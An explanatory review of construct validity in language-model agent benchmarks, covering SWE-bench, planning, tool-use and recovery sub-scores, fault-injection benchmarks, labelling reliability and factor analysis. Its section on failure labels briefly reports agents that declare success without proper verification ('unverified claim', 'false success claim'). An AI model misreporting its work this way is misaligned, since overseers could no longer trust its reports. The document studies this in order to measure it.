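# Construct validity of agent capability scores: what factor analysis shows about planning, tool use and recovery in language-model agents

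## What an agent score claims to measure

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, whereas a simple chatbot gives one answer. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the results. Benchmarks usually report one success rate, and many add separate scores for planning, tool use and recovery from errors. A score has construct validity to the extent that it reflects the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing. Psychologists have studied construct validity since the 1950s, often with factor analysis, a family of methods for estimating how many different things a set of scores reflects. Researchers who study AI agents have begun to examine construct validity only recently.

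### From a bug report to a percentage

Fixing a software bug is probably the most familiar agent task. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) built a benchmark around it from pull requests (proposed code changes) that popular open-source projects had accepted. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), each change had to address a real issue, meaning a bug report or a request, and come with tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code as it stood when somebody reported the problem. It must return a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

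An agent is a model together with its scaffold, the program around the model (many papers say "harness"). The model cannot open a file by itself, so the scaffold supplies tools such as a search command and a terminal, executes the commands the model writes and returns the results. The scaffold also sends the model the issue, and may add memory or automatic retries.

A run is one recorded attempt at a task, including every action and tool result. For example, an agent fixing a bug might search for a function mentioned in the issue, read three files, reproduce the error, edit the wrong file, see a test fail, undo the edit and find the right place on the second try. The benchmark scores only the final patch, by running tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing and tests that passed before and should still pass. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved. An Anthropic engineering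 guide from January 2026 makes the same distinction between record and outcome, using a flight-booking agent as its example. The agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The scoring also treats different kinds of failure alike. *SWE-bench* lists six possible outcomes once a patch applies. A patch may fix the issue but break something else, fix half of the issue and break nothing, or leave the code worse than before. All of these score zero, as does a patch that changes nothing of consequence. Leaderboards then rank agents by the share of tasks they resolve. An agent that resolves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of the original benchmark, scores 80%. This is an aggregate score, a single number that combines results over many tasks or over several benchmarks.

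Developers find aggregate scores hard to act on. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe teams that see an aggregate score move by a few points without knowing why. Sub-scores may help by grading one part of the work, such as planning or recovery. Nobody can observe planning ability directly, so people infer it from an agent's runs. Psychologists call an attribute inferred in this way a construct.

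### What a reader can conclude from 80%

The 80% score describes what happened on these 500 tasks, where this agent produced 400 patches that passed the tests. Accepting that result requires trusting only the marking, which can be wrong. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) notes that the original SWE-bench contained vague issues, misleading tests and unsolvable tasks, which is why OpenAI had professional developers check the 500 tasks in the Verified set. In other kinds of work, "passed" is ambiguous. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which examines the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, distinguishes between whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy and whether it was right to commit to an action. An evaluator may assess one of these well and another badly.

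Predicting that the agent will resolve a similar share of other bugs requires more than the score itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for such inferences. The test tasks should be independent of the model, so that it has not trained on them. There should also be enough tasks, and they should be a fair sample of those the reader cares about. Applying the score to a different benchmark also requires evidence that performance stays similar when the tasks change.

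An agent's score on one set of tasks may not carry over to similar tasks. In May 2025, when leading agents reported more than 60% on SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found that the best agent resolved only 19.25% of a set of newer issues. The same project measured 43.20% on the Verified tasks, so differences in how people run the tests explain part of the gap, but not most of it. Unfamiliar code explains little of the rest. On new issues from repositories that SWE-bench had already used, the best agent resolved 22.96%, against 18.89% on issues from other repositories. The vetting of the Verified tasks may have made them easier, and models may have seen some of the older fixes in training. These agents are now out of date, but the case shows how much scores can differ between tasks that seem similar.

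Rankings may generalise to new tasks better than percentage scores do. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a remake of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, that was built with the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Testing whether this also holds for agents would require more tasks, but not a theory of how agents succeed.

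The claim that the agent is good at planning is different, because the 400 successes behind its 80% score could come from planning, from wide knowledge of popular code libraries, or from a scaffold that reruns the tests after every edit. Another hundred bug fixes of the usual kind would not distinguish between these explanations, but a different kind of task could, such as a long one in an unfamiliar system with no tests to rerun. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the fixed pass rule in SWE-bench and two other well-known agent benchmarks captures the intended ability at all.

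Calling a sub-score "planning" does not show that it measures a separate ability. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a technical report on a small language model, uses a benchmark called APTBench that scores planning and action separately. In the coding tasks, planning means knowing which step to execute next, and action means writing correct terminal commands. Both are sensible things to test. For mathematics, the report makes the stronger claim that planning, action and feedback are "orthogonal" dimensions, meaning that they are independent of one another. Sorting questions under three headings cannot establish that independence.

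### Accounts of construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) is the classic account of the idea. It defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to be reflected in test performance, and one of its examples is "ability to plan experiments". The paper imagines a test that predicts how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. To use the test only to predict sweating, a researcher just has to show that its predictions are accurate. To claim that it measures proneness to anxiety, the researcher must also consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The researcher then has to check whether high scorers seem tense to their friends, whether scores differ between groups of patients in the expected order, and whether scores are unrelated to career aims, as they should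 be if ambition plays no part.

Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expectations a nomological network. It links a construct to observations and to other constructs, and these links give the construct its meaning. For an agent's planning score, one expectation might be that the performance of high-scoring agents drops less as tasks get longer. Another might be that the score changes little when a tool returns its results in a new format. Someone has to write these expectations down before the results can count for or against them.

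*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) shifted attention from the test to what people do with its scores. It treats validity as a property of an interpretation, so the same planning score might be good evidence for one use and poor evidence for another. Messick applies the term "construct validity" to every interpretation of a score, including a simple forecast. A forecast can still be justified by its record of success, but a claim about planning requires ruling out other explanations for the score.

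Two of the flaws Messick identifies in tests also apply to agent scores. A test can be too narrow, as when a planning score covers only the choice of the next step and omits revising a plan after it fails, which many people would count as half of planning. Factors unrelated to the construct can also affect a score. An agent with a sound plan may lose marks for a misplaced comma in a tool call. Such factors can raise scores too. Messick mentions musicians who sight-read a piece they have already practised, and a model whose training data included a bug's fix has much the same advantage.

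Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that this literature overcomplicates a simple idea. They consider a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They treat relations with other attributes as irrelevant to validity and say researchers should study how the attribute produces the score. Validating a planning score would then mean showing that agents have something that can properly be called planning, and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

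Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares these accounts for language models and sides with Cronbach and Meehl. The causal account, Freiesleben argues, asks for something nobody can yet supply. Research on the inner workings of models has found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. The account of Messick and of Kane, who later refined it, avoids that demand but offers little help in saying what the construct is in the first place. A network does offer that help, and it is cheaper to test on models than on people, since the same model can sit any number of tests. (That last advantage is smaller for agents, whose runs take many steps each.)

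Freiesleben proposes that benchmark builders start with the network, laying out which narrow tasks make up a capability and how that capability should relate to others. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that independent benchmarks of the same task agree. Only then would they combine the task scores into a capability score and check whether it relates to other capabilities as the network predicts. Freiesleben suggests basing the first network on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human abilities. In Freiesleben's sketch of this network, planning is one of the tasks that make up reasoning. Anyone who reports planning and reasoning as separate agent abilities is therefore using a different network and should say which.

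One objection is that the theory describes people, and Freiesleben grants that abilities in language models may be related to each other differently. A mismatch between prediction and result is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark may be bad or the theory may be wrong, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size" also still applies, because scores can correlate for reasons unrelated to the supposed ability.

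For agents, the dispute matters most when the scores line up as a network predicts. Cronbach and Meehl would count that as support, Messick would ask what use the score has to serve, and Borsboom would still want a causal explanation. They would disagree less about scores that don't fit, since, as Freiesleben notes, some systematic pattern should follow if planning does cause differences in scores. However, two separate abilities might improve together in every agent tested so far, and would then look like one.

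### Agreement where it should be, and difference where it should be

Researchers check such patterns mainly through convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same construct agree strongly, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different constructs agree less.

Suppose graders score agents' planning by reading the plans they write before repairing software. A second planning score comes from travel tasks, in which agents have to book trains and hotels in a workable order. If both scores reflect planning, agents that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. A third score, for recovery, rates what agents do after a command fails in the software tasks. The software planning score should correlate more strongly with the travel planning score than with the recovery score. If it correlates more strongly with recovery, it probably reflects skill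 with code or the habits of whoever graded the software runs. The multitrait-multimethod design makes this comparison systematically by measuring several constructs with each of several methods.

How strongly scores for different capabilities should correlate depends on the theory of those capabilities. Freiesleben describes discriminant analysis as a check that scores for unrelated capabilities, such as reasoning and social intelligence, do not correlate at all. Planning and recovery are related, since an agent that recovers from an error often has to make a new plan. Their scores should therefore correlate somewhat, but a near-perfect correlation would raise doubt about whether they measure separate capabilities.

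### How often benchmark builders offer evidence

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how language-model benchmarks in general fare on these points. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. The team then checked a language model's judgement against human labels on a sample of 50 and used the model to screen out unsuitable articles, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed those, kept 445 and answered a long questionnaire about each, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the article's conclusions.

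Of the 445 articles, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes articles whose authors pointed to the realism of their tasks or suggested that their design better captured what users intend. The closest thing in the review to convergent evidence was a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which 35.2% of the articles included, but such a comparison doesn't necessarily test whether the benchmarks agree. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

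Where two experts read the same article in the review, they agreed only moderately. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and covers no articles after 2024, so the share among 2026 agent benchmarks could be higher or lower.

Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the articles they reviewed set out to measure a composite. They give "agentic capabilities" as an example, with sub-abilities such as recognising what a user intends and producing structured output. They advise benchmark builders to measure the sub-abilities separately. Builders who do this still have to find out whether the sub-abilities are distinct, because a benchmark can report separate scores for planning and recovery that rise and fall together across agents.

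## How an agent's run is split into planning, tool-use and recovery scores

A planning or recovery score needs a rule for grading what happens during a run, whereas a success rate needs only a rule for grading how the run ends. Benchmark builders use three methods to grade what happens during a run. Some test a single step and give the agent a correct record of the earlier steps. Some label the agent's actions after it has worked through the whole task. Others make a tool fail during the task to see whether the agent recovers.

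### Testing one step at a time

Tool use is the easiest ability to test in isolation. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for a call to a single tool. In a typical test, the agent receives a request and a list of tools, and a program compares its call with an answer key. Separate scores can measure whether the agent was right to call a tool, picked the right one and filled in the right parameters. Some benchmarks check only that the call is well formed, so a call with an invented customer number can pass. Running the call and inspecting the result catches more of these mistakes.

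T-Eval, an early benchmark of this type, also scores planning and reasoning. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the planning score compares the tools the agent proposes with a reference set. For the reasoning score, the agent sees the solution so far and predicts the next tool call, which the benchmark compares with the expected call.

Scoring a plan as a set of tools ignores their order, so a plan to email a report before writing it can still match the reference. Other benchmarks therefore represent the plan as a graph, with tools as points and dependencies as arrows, and score the points and arrows separately. A common measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions. If the reference plan has four tools and the agent names five, three of them correct, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67.

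Because every agent continues from the same correct history, a mistake at the second step does not affect the score for the fifth. This makes agents easy to compare, but it removes much of what people mean by planning, since the agent never faces the consequences of its earlier choices, and it leaves the agent with no errors to recover from. If the answer key has only one solution, agents also lose points for taking other good routes to the same result.

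### Labelling a whole run

AgentBoard, another early benchmark, runs the agent and reports a progress rate, which compares the agent's path with the expected one. An agent that gets most of the way before failing earns partial credit, whereas a success rate would give it none. But the progress rate still relies on an expected path, and it doesn't show whether a poor plan or a bad tool call stopped the agent.

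In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the expected path with a graph of evidence. Their benchmark, TAE-Bench, has 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In one, the agent audits expense claims. The graph for such a task might contain the amount on a receipt, the company's rule on alcohol and the decision these two facts support. It doesn't matter whether the agent reads the receipt from the photograph or with text-recognition software. To build the graphs, three people solved every task independently, and the team merged their findings into 11,846 facts, intermediate results and required end states, each with an automatic check.

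A program then gives every tool call in a run one of four labels. A call is "effective" if it is the first to establish an item in the graph, or if a later call used its output to do so. Failed calls are errors, exact copies of earlier successful calls are repeats, and all other calls are redundant. The effective interaction rate is the share of effective calls in a run, averaged over the tasks the agent solved. On one task that both models solved, 2 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 3 steps produced new evidence, compared with 2 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 15.

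Liu and colleagues ran 27 models in the same scaffold. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 tasks that required working out a strategy. Astra averaged 26.2 calls on these tasks, with an effective rate of 52.4%, while Kimi averaged 62.4 calls, with an effective rate of 33.9%. This difference doesn't appear in the success rate, and its cause can't be determined from the effective rate, because a redundant call can come from a bad plan, a misread result or sensible double-checking. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs may not credit some useful exploration.

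Named failure labels come closer to scores for separate abilities. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) defines six decisions an agent has to get right: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. It also adopts nine categories of failure from an earlier scheme, AgentRx, including choosing the wrong tool, passing the wrong argument, misreading an observation and failing to recover from a mistake. It adds separate labels for the source of the error and its impact, since the same wrong argument might waste a few seconds in one run and expose private data in another.

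Mazaheri and Mazaheri audited 15 existing benchmarks and found that nine directly scored tool execution, two directly scored the agent's decisions about when to act, ask or stop, and none directly scored efficiency. TAE-Bench addresses the lack of direct efficiency scoring.

The researchers' own test of the labels uses 1,342 written items instead of live runs. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the items and the correct answers, and no human checked a sample. In 684 of the items, a model reads a short description of a situation and picks one of the six decisions. Seven of the eight models tested got between 87% and 95% of these right when the prompt listed the options. A model can therefore do well by recognising that an agent should recover, without having to repair anything.

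### Making tools fail

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, directly test how well agents recover from tool faults. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, each requiring a chain of 5 to 15 calls to simulated tools. Each task has five versions, one without faults and four with a different type of fault each, for a total of 2,000 test cases. A fault can be announced, such as a "service unavailable" error, or silent, such as a negative stock count returned in the proper format. It can also be temporary, so that a retry works, or permanent, so that the agent has to find another tool or, if none exists, stop and report the problem.

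When several tools could do the same job, the program puts the fault in whichever one the agent tries first, so no agent can avoid it by a lucky choice. All agents receive the same false reply. The recovery rate is the number of runs in which the agent recovered divided by the number in which it encountered the fault. Retrying, rerouting and stopping all count as recovery if they are appropriate for the fault, whether or not the agent completes the task.

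When the prompt warned of possible failures, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of announced temporary faults and 38% of announced permanent ones. For silent faults, the averages were about 28% and 18%. The recovery rate for silent faults therefore reflects both noticing a fault and responding to it. If an agent believes the negative stock count, it has no reason to look for another source, so the run doesn't test whether it could have found one.

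Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of undisturbed tasks but only 49.0% of those with announced temporary faults. When Zhu and colleagues added to the prompt a warning about faults and some advice on handling them, the model completed 75.5% of the tasks with faults. A low recovery score may thus partly reflect what the prompt led the model to expect. Among open-weight models, recovery improved much less with model size than ordinary task success did. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery is a distinct ability, though the finding is based on only six models.

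In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) give the agent a run that already contains errors. Some of their 10,626 cases come from real runs with errors. They made the others by inserting errors into correct runs, using 14 types that range from a missing parameter to running two steps in parallel when one needs the other's result. The agent sees the current plan as a graph, along with the latest results from simulated tools, and has to write a diagnosis and a revised plan. In the easier cases the error occurred in the previous round, and in the harder ones it has spread or new errors have occurred.

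Three groups of five criteria cover the structure of the new plan, the diagnosis and the quality of the repair. A language model scores 13 of the 15 criteria as 1, 0.5 or 0. For another, a program checks whether it can read the plan. The last criterion scores the result of carrying out the plan. An agent that fails gets 0, and one that succeeds gets the minimum number of rounds needed divided by the number it took, capped at 1. For example, an agent that takes six rounds when three would be enough gets 0.5.

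Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average on the easier cases, 69.2 out of 100, with 78.9 for diagnosis but only 55.2 for repair. GPT-4o mini averaged 42.0. Yet the two models' plans led to a completed task almost equally often, in 94.8% and 89.3% of cases. Guan and colleagues conclude that completion rates conceal poor recovery. Much of the detail that their scores add depends on the judge's opinion, so they rescored five of the models with GPT-4o as the judge, and the averages changed little. The results are therefore unlikely to come from one judge's quirks, although two language models could share the same preferences.

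### One word, several measurements

T-Eval's planning score measures whether an agent can identify the tools a task needs. In APTBench, planning means knowing which step to execute next, which is close to what T-Eval calls reasoning. Comparing the two planning scores would therefore compare different skills, and might miss the similarity between APTBench's planning score and T-Eval's reasoning score. ParaRecover has no score called planning, but its structure score measures whether a revised plan has the right dependencies and accounts for what the agent has already done, which neither of the other benchmarks' planning scores requires.

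ToolMaze and ParaRecover also define recovery differently. Suppose a currency converter goes offline permanently, and the agent switches to another one after needlessly repeating four lookups that had already worked. ToolMaze would count this as a full recovery and record the wasted calls in a separate cost score, while ParaRecover would deduct marks for the extra rounds. If no other converter exists and the agent stops with an explanation, ToolMaze still counts that as a recovery, but ParaRecover's last criterion gives 0 to any plan that doesn't complete the task.

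Three models appear in both benchmarks, which allows a rough check on whether the scores agree. On ParaRecover's easier cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 58.2 for repair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.2. The order reversed for average success under faults when Zhu and colleagues ran their tests with the warning prompt: Gemini scored 46.3%, Sonnet 42.0% and DeepSeek 40.8%. Without the warning, DeepSeek came first, as it did on ParaRecover. Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but anyone who treats the two scores as measures of the same construct would need to show that they agree across many more models.

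### Why sub-scores from one run are not independent

An early error can prevent a run from testing later skills. An agent that looks up the wrong customer in its first call may never reach the step that tests its planning. ToolMaze leaves a task out of an agent's recovery rate if the agent goes wrong before it reaches the faulty tool. A weak agent's recovery rate therefore covers only the tasks where it got as far as the faulty tool, which are probably the easier ones for it.

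The effective interaction rate has a similar problem because it covers only solved tasks. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro solved 3 of the 43 strategy tasks in TAE-Bench, so its effective rate of 33.0% is based on at most three runs, while Astra's is based on up to 28. Comparing two models only on tasks that both solved helps. On 158 such tasks across the whole benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that Astra's effective rate was about 8 points higher than GPT-6.1 Terra's. But this comparison leaves out every task that only one of the models solved.

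Allowing only one label per call or run can also make the labels' shares depend on each other. Each call in TAE-Bench gets one label, so a larger share of errors leaves fewer calls that can be labelled effective. If a scheme assigns each failed run to a single category, as AgentRx does, a run attributed to a wrong tool cannot also count as a failure to recover, even if the agent also failed to recover. The categories' shares will then tend to move in opposite directions, regardless of the underlying abilities.

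Recovery can be scored only when an agent makes an error, so the scores are less precise for agents that make few errors. Suppose two agents each make 200 tool calls and have a true recovery rate of 50%. One gets 95% of its calls right and makes 10 errors, while the other gets 60% right and makes 80. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the estimated recovery rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of errors. This is about 16 percentage points for the accurate agent and about 6 for the inaccurate one.

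The accurate agent has roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, by luck alone. For the other agent, a score that far from 50% would be very rare. The accurate agent would need 1,600 calls to make 80 errors. In practice the imbalance is probably worse, since several errors in one run often share a cause and so give less information than the same number of independent errors would. The few errors a good agent makes may also be unusually hard to recover from, in which case its recovery rate would be biased downwards as well as noisy.

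Noise of this size can make recovery look like a separate ability. Suppose true recovery rates vary across agents with a standard deviation of 10 points and have a true correlation of 0.8 with tool-use accuracy. Noise multiplies this correlation by the square root of the true variance divided by the total variance. With 10 errors per agent, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(100/350), or about 0.43, even if tool-use accuracy is measured perfectly. With 80 errors per agent, it would be about 0.70.

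Injecting faults largely solves the problem of having too few chances to observe recovery. ToolMaze gives each agent up to 400 chances to recover from each type of fault. With 400 chances and a true recovery rate of 50%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. ParaRecover also gives every agent the same history. The drawback is that agents are tested on faults chosen by the benchmark's designers, and an agent that handles a crashed server well may still be bad at noticing that it has misread the task.

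### How reliably people and models label failures

Any score based on labels also depends on whether two people would label the same run the same way. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. Two people independently labelled 200 failed runs by leading models, using 12 failure modes such as a bug in an algorithm, a wrong factual answer or a missing file. Their agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The team then calibrated a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to do the same job. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.51, and it went on to label 6,028 runs.

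The paper's appendix describes the human study differently, with 182 runs, two panels of three people and 18 candidate labels. There, 0.66 is the agreement across all 18 labels, and the 12 that each reached at least 0.5 were kept. The dropped labels included "premature termination", which one panel never used. On either account, people agree well enough for broad comparisons, but a difference of a few points between two agents' failure rates could easily come from the labelling.

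Correcting for chance matters because most failures are absent from most runs. If two people each marked a failure in a random 10% of runs, they would agree on 82% of runs. At that frequency, a kappa of 0.66 corresponds to about 94% raw agreement and 0.51 to about 91%, so by raw agreement the automated judge would look nearly as good as a person. The judge in ParaRecover matched human scores exactly 81% of the time, a figure not corrected for chance. Guan and colleagues also refined the judge's prompt against human labels, which may have inflated the agreement.

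Reliability varies between labels too. On the six failure modes where the Harbor judge did best, its agreement with people averaged 0.61, compared with 0.71 between the human panels. Shi and colleagues merged the other six into a category called "Others". These included the "unverified claim", where an agent declares success without a proper check. The judge marked this failure far less often than people did. Changing the definition of one label can also change how often the judge uses another. When the team tightened the definition of a "false success claim", cases moved into "unverified claim", though the agents' behaviour hadn't changed.

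Even perfect agreement on these 12 labels would not produce a planning score. The label closest to planning is "plan over implementation", for agents that announce their next step and then end the run without taking it, and no label is called recovery. Someone would still have to decide whether a bug in an algorithm counts as bad planning, bad tool use or neither.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that a judge model's accuracy at diagnosing failures can depend partly on being given a list of categories. They asked eight models to diagnose 400 short written traces, first with the failure categories in the prompt and then without them, and matched the free-form answers to the categories afterwards. Without the list, accuracy fell by 14 to 40 points, to between 54% and 62% for every model. Errors in the matching could account for a few points of the drop. The diagnoses treated as correct also came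 from a single Claude model, so a low score may sometimes mean only that a model described the failure differently.

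## How a factor model tests whether sub-scores measure different things

Planning, tool-use and recovery scores for a few dozen agents form a score matrix, with one row per agent and one column per sub-score. Factor analysis uses the correlations between the columns to estimate how many unobserved variables, called factors, could produce them, and how strongly each sub-score depends on each factor. If planning and recovery are separate abilities, they should ideally appear as separate factors, but often they don't. A made-up set of scores shows why.

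The battery has six sub-scores: two for planning (say, in software repair and in travel booking), two for tool use and two for recovery. By construction, the agents have three abilities, and each sub-score depends on only one of them.

### From abilities to correlations

The common-factor model is x = Λf + ε, where x is the list of an agent's six sub-scores, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across agents. The list f gives the agent's standing on the three factors, scaled the same way. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with a row for each sub-score and a column for each factor. A loading is how many standard deviations a sub-score rises when the factor rises by one standard deviation. The term ε (epsilon) covers whatever affects only one sub-score, such as an oddly worded task or luck. The equation suits continuous scores, but individual pass-or-fail results need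 a different model.

In the battery, every sub-score has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor and 0 on the other two. The square of the loading, 0.64, is the sub-score's communality, the share of its variance that comes from the factor. The other 0.36 is its uniqueness.

An analyst can't observe f, so can't check the equation for each agent. But the equation implies that the correlations between sub-scores are given by the matrix ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, which the analyst can compare with the observed correlations. Φ (capital phi) contains the correlations between the factors, and Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. Ψ (psi) has the uniquenesses on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, because the model assumes that what is peculiar to one sub-score is uncorrelated with what is peculiar to another.

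For any two sub-scores in the battery, the formula gives a correlation equal to the product of their two loadings and the correlation between their factors. Two planning scores share a factor, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A planning score and a recovery score correlate at 0.64φ, where φ is the correlation between the two abilities. For simplicity, all three pairs of abilities have the same φ. Scores for different abilities therefore correlate at 0.32 when φ is 0.5 and at 0.576 when φ is 0.9, which is close to the 0.64 for two scores of the same ability.

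*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes convergent and discriminant validity in terms of factor loadings. Two scores meant to measure the same ability should both load on its factor, and a score meant to measure something else should load on it less. The battery passes that test perfectly whatever the correlation φ between the factors. But if φ is 0.9, a user could still predict most of the variation in agents' recovery ability from their planning scores, so the loadings need to be read together with Φ, the matrix of factor correlations.

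### Searching for factors and testing a proposed set

In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst chooses the number of factors and estimates every loading from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies a structure beforehand by fixing some loadings at zero, then checks whether the model can still reproduce the correlations.

The choice between an exploratory and a confirmatory model matters a lot when a benchmark has few sub-scores. Six sub-scores have 15 correlations between them. An exploratory model with three factors has 18 loadings, 15 of which are free once the orientation of the factors is fixed. With as many free parameters as correlations, it can match almost any data exactly, so a good fit is no evidence for it. A confirmatory model estimates only six loadings and three correlations between factors. This leaves six degrees of freedom, so the model can fail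 to fit the data. Researchers therefore need the confirmatory model to test whether a benchmark with two sub-scores for each of three abilities measures those abilities separately.

A hypothesis specified beforehand can also fail outright. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac grouped 12 language-model tests under abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, with a general ability above them. The fitted model gave two of those abilities a negative leftover variance. Variances cannot be negative, so they dropped the model and explored the data without it.

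### Why principal components are something else

Many studies of benchmark scores use principal component analysis, which looks similar to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that has the largest variance, then the one with the next largest variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each weighted sum is called a component, and its variance is its eigenvalue. Six standardised scores have a total variance of 6, so their eigenvalues add up to 6.

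| Correlation between abilities (φ) | Correlation between scores for different abilities | Eigenvalues | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.64, 1.64, 1.64, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.92, 1.00, 1.00, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.576 | 3.94, 0.49, 0.49, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 66% |

Principal components are weighted sums of the scores, so they include unique variance as well as shared variance. Kearns points out that this is equivalent to a factor model in which ε is zero and all the variance in the scores is attributed to the abilities. In the battery with φ at 0.9, the second component has a variance of 0.49. Only 0.13 of that comes from the abilities. The other 0.36, about three-quarters of the total, is unique to individual scores, so it would be a mistake to interpret this component as a skill. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks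 to Skills*, chose a factor method over components because one erratic task with a large variance can dominate a component.

It is less clear whether the choice changes much in practice. Kearns used both approaches to predict results on 19 withheld sets of reasoning questions. The factor-based predictions had a lower average squared error, 1.156 against 1.473, and were better on 12 of the 19 sets. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the factor-based model also had information about model size, so the comparison is suggestive at most. The choice hardly matters for ranking agents, because the first component of the battery gives all six scores equal weight, which makes it their average.

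### Turning the axes

Exploratory factor analysis has no single solution, because an analyst can rotate the factors, changing the loadings without changing the correlations they imply. Analysts usually look for a rotation in which each score loads heavily on few factors.

Varimax, a popular rotation method, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique methods such as oblimin allow them to correlate. In the battery with φ at 0.9, an oblique rotation can recover the true structure, in which each sub-score loads 0.8 on its own factor and 0 on the others, and the factors correlate at 0.9. Varimax instead gives each sub-score a loading of about 0.61 on its own factor and 0.36 on each of the others. Every sub-score would then appear to mix three unrelated abilities, when each one reflects a single ability closely related to the other two.

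Rotation also changes how dominant a factor seems. Before rotation, the first of the battery's three factors accounts for 93% of the variance that the sub-scores share. After varimax rotation, each factor accounts for a third of it. The 66% in the table is a share of all the variance, including the variance unique to each sub-score. A claim such as "one factor explains 75%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variance it refers to and whether the factors were rotated.

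Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used oblimin on twelve benchmarks because varimax would have hidden the dominant factor Zhu wanted to measure. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applied varimax to features of agents' recorded runs. Varimax can make the factors easier to describe, but it forces them to be uncorrelated, so their lack of correlation isn't evidence that the traits are independent.

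### How well a wrong model can fit

Fit indices measure how far the correlations implied by a model lie from the observed ones. The standardised root mean squared residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the two. The root mean squared error of approximation (RMSEA) also measures misfit but penalises a model for its free parameters. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no scores are related, and a CFI of 1 is a perfect score. Kearns gives the usual conventions, under which a model is acceptable if its CFI is at least 0.90 and its RMSEA and SRMR are at most 0.10, and excellent if its CFI is at least 0.95 and the other two are at most 0.06.

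Suppose an analyst wrongly fits a single factor to the battery, which measures three abilities. When the abilities correlate at 0.5 (φ = 0.5), the fit is poor, with a CFI of about 0.68 and an RMSEA of about 0.27. When φ is 0.9, the CFI is 0.98, the SRMR is 0.02 and the RMSEA is 0.08. The first two values indicate excellent fit and the third indicates acceptable fit, although the model is still wrong. Sampling error doesn't explain this, because the figures come from the exact correlations. The indices measure how closely a model reproduces the correlations between scores, and a model that merges three abilities correlated at 0.9 still reproduces them closely.

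### Adding a general factor

An analyst who wants to explain why factors correlate can add a general factor. In a higher-order model, the general factor sits above the others and affects the sub-scores only through them. In the battery with φ at 0.9, planning, tool use and recovery would each load 0.95 on the general factor (the square root of 0.9). In a bifactor model, the general factor affects every sub-score directly, and each ability's pair of sub-scores also has a narrower group factor, uncorrelated with the general one. The group factor for planning then represents whatever the two planning scores share beyond general ability.

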